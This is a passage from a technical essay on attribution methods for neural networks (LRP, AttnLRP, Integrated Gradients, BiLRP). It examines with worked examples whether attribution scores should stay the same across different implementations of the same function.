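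The rule breaks down when terms with different numbers of factors are added before a multiplication. Consider (x₁ + x₂·x₃)·x₄ at (6, 2, 3, 1), where the output is 12. The bracket contains one term with a single factor and one with two, so it has no obvious count:

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket counts as one factor | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Bracket counts as two factors | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
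| Expanded into x₁·x₄ + x₂·x₃·x₄ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| IG, zero baseline | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Using the average count of 1.5 doesn't help either, because x₄ then gets 4.8. Counting factors makes the scores independent of bracketing but dependent on whether the program expands the bracket. The halving rule, by contrast, gives (3, 1.5, 1.5, 6) in both forms. Almost every transformer contains sums like this one, because its skip connections produce sums that later layers multiply.

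Biases cause the same difficulty. In the earlier example of k·(x + 1), the term x in the bracket has one factor and the term 1 has none. Counting the bracket as one factor gives the same scores as halving, and those scores change when the program expands the bracket.

A softmax weight doesn't correspond to any number of factors, because there is no n for which scaling the logits by t multiplies the weight by tⁿ. We could estimate n at the actual logits, using the slope of the log weight against log t at t = 1. For logits of 0 and ln 3, this gives 0.27 for the larger weight and −0.82 for the smaller one, and we can't sensibly share credit using a negative number of factors.

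### Methods that use only the function

IG, Shapley values and LOO avoid the problem completely, but they need more computation. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, IG needs one of each for every step along its path, and LOO needs a forward pass for every feature. You et al. describe this as a basic trade-off between computational efficiency and the axioms.

Gradient × Input avoids the trade-off because it satisfies implementation invariance and takes as little compute as LRP. But it counts products more than once, and gradients become noisy in deep networks. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner et al., 2020) cites earlier work showing that gradients grow larger, more variable and less informative with every added layer.

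IG also introduces a new choice, because its scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including all zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, a blurred image and a paraphrased sentence. None of them is right for every purpose. However, users can see the baseline, report it and discuss what it means, whereas most never learn the order in which a library multiplies matrices, which its programmers probably chose for speed. IG also performed worse than both versions of LRP in most of the removal tests on transformers, so adopting it to satisfy the axiom could make explanations less accurate.

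### Credit for pairs and groups

A product depends on its factors jointly, so we can also credit the factors together instead of dividing the credit between them. In the two-token example, the output is x₂·(x₁² + x₂²), which is 10 at (1, 2). The second token alone accounts for 8, and the other 2 require both tokens. These amounts are the same for (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV), and AttnLRP's scores for the two orders differ only in how they divide the 2.

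Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP, a version of LRP that scores pairs. It explains how similar a network finds two inputs, measured by the dot product of the vectors that the network computes for them. For each entry of these vectors, BiLRP runs ordinary LRP once on each input. It then multiplies every score from the first input by every score from the second, and adds up the results:

R(i, i′) = Σₘ Rᵢ(φₘ) · Rᵢ′(φ′ₘ)

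Here φₘ and φ′ₘ are the m-th entries of the two vectors. The scores add up to the similarity if the network has no biases.

Scoring pairs avoids the product rule but doesn't guarantee implementation invariance. With the γ-rule at γ = 0, BiLRP's score for a pair of features is the second derivative times the two feature values, which depends only on the function. Larger values of γ make the scores depend on how the linear layers are written, but Eberle and colleagues found that they gave better explanations. A method by Tsang and colleagues fails more directly, as *Explaining Explanations* points out, because it finds interactions from a network's first layer, which can differ between equivalent networks. That paper's own method, Integrated Hessians, extends IG to pairs and satisfies the axiom.

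The number of pairs is a practical problem. Comparing two images of 50,000 pixels each produces 2.5 billion pairs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses BiLRP to explain why networks judge images to be similar, and makes the result readable by combining pixels into patches and leaving out scores close to zero. In deeper networks, pairs aren't enough. One layer of linear attention multiplies three factors, and a second layer multiplies three outputs of the first, so a single term can contain nine factors.

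Larger groups of features keep the explanation short, but the method has to treat each group as a unit. Adding up LRP scores within a group doesn't remove the dependence. For x₁ and x₂ together, the two programs for 2·3·4 give totals of 12 and 18, although removing both features at once lowers the output by 24 in either program. A 2025 paper that You and colleagues cite, also with You as first author, proves that no method that scores single features can faithfully explain polynomials with correlated inputs, and uses this result to argue for scoring groups.

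*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a related reason why one score per token may not be enough. An additive model adds up a fixed weight for each token, so the review "good good good" should score higher than "good". A single-layer transformer that ignores word order can't do this, because its softmax weights sum to 1 and averaging identical value vectors gives the same vector however often the word occurs. Leemann and colleagues prove that such a transformer can represent no additive model, apart from trivial cases, and report experiments in which the problem persists in practical models that do encode word order.

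One proposed method gives each token two scores, a value and an importance that determines how much the value counts relative to those of other tokens. In the earlier attention layer, the tokens would have values of 8 and 4 and importances of 0 and ln 3. Weighting the values by a softmax over the importances gives the output of 5. The method fits the scores to the model's outputs, so they don't depend on how the model is implemented.

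The theorem doesn't make individual scores wrong, because IG divides the output for one particular text, and its scores don't have to predict the output for another. But the theorem does mean that users shouldn't expect removing a word to lower the output by exactly that word's score.

### The case for keeping the dependence

There is a case for keeping the dependence, although all of these remedies are based on the assumption that it is a fault. LRP passes messages backwards through a network, and Pahde and colleagues write that the network's structure affects such methods "by design". That structure is part of how the network reaches its predictions, and people who debug or modify the network need to know about it.

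LRP also scores the neurons inside the network. *Playing the network backward* describes research that uses these scores to correct image models that rely on misleading cues, and to find the attention heads that retrieve facts from a text. These neurons and heads exist only in a particular implementation. Tracking relevance inside the network also helps improve LRP itself, which is how Ali and colleagues arrived at CP-LRP.

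The axiom only covers the scores of input features, though, so a method can score internal neurons without violating it. Gradient × Input gives a score of 24 to the intermediate result 6 in (x₁·x₂)·x₃ and to the intermediate result 12 in x₁·(x₂·x₃). The two programs have different internal neurons, but each input gets the same score in both.

A better argument for keeping the dependence is that two programs can compute the same function but use different inputs to reach the answer. Imagine a function that returns 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1. One program reads x₁ first and stops as soon as it finds a 1, and another does the same starting with x₂. At (1, 1), the first program reads only x₁ and the second reads only x₂, so it is natural to credit x₁ for the first program's answer and x₂ for the second's. Implementation invariance rules out any method that assigns credit this way. Shapley values split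 the credit equally, and LOO gives both inputs zero.

This example shows that not every kind of explanation has to satisfy the axiom. An account of what a function does should be the same for both programs, but an account of the steps a program took should differ. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's similar distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and how that algorithm is implemented. It notes that a complete record of a network's computation, which is always available, proves that the network returns its output but is usually too long to be a good explanation. LRP could be useful as a summary of that record.

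### Whether LRP's scores describe the steps

This defence covers AttnLRP only if AttnLRP's scores change because something relevant about the steps has changed. Both programs for x₁·x₂·x₃ use all three inputs in full, and doubling x₁ doubles the output in either program. In a linear attention layer, changing the order of multiplication also leaves every learned weight unchanged. Yet the halving rule gives x₁ twice as much credit in one program as in the other, and neither of its derivations explains why a factor should count for less if the program multiplies it earlier.

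A defender could reply that (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are different algorithms. The first compares every pair of tokens, while the second combines all keys and values into one matrix and then multiplies each query by it. An explanation of the algorithm should mention this difference, but it doesn't follow that the token that supplies the query should get more credit when its query is multiplied last. AttnLRP's scores also change when a program implements SiLU or softmax as several simpler operations, or moves a query's bias into a separate term, and few people would call these different ways of reasoning.

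There is also some evidence that versions of LRP describe a network's steps poorly. *When Explanations Lie* tested whether attribution methods' explanations change, as they should, when a network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition and several similar methods failed, and DeepLIFT was the only method of this kind that passed. An explanation that hardly changes when the weights do can't contain much information about what the network learned. This criticism applies less to the ε-rule, which gives the same scores as Gradient × Input on ReLU networks and so responds to changes in the weights as the gradient does.

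*Playing the network backward* suggests that heatmaps are part of the problem. It describes the backward pass of gradients and LRP as a game in which two players choose a route from the output to an input. Each method corresponds to a set of probabilities for the routes, and a heatmap records only where the routes end. Two calculations can therefore have the same heatmap but no routes in common. For example, one might reach x₁ only through neuron a and x₂ only through neuron b, while the other does the reverse.

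The study compares calculations by the Hellinger distance between their route probabilities, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the calculations share no routes. When the researchers randomised a network's weights layer by layer, this distance separated the trained network from the randomised ones even where the heatmaps stayed similar. Comparing routes is therefore a better way to find differences in a network's steps than comparing input scores. However, both calculations must run on the same graph of neurons, so the method can't directly compare (x₁·x₂)·x₃ with x₁·(x₂·x₃), which have different intermediate results.

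Researchers who develop propagation methods also rely on implementation invariance. To test BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues wrote a similarity function by hand, so that they knew the correct explanation, and trained a neural network to reproduce it exactly. They reasoned that the two should have the same explanation because they were "exact functional copies". Anyone who rejects the axiom has to give up this kind of test, because the trained network might reach the same outputs by different steps and so need a different explanation.
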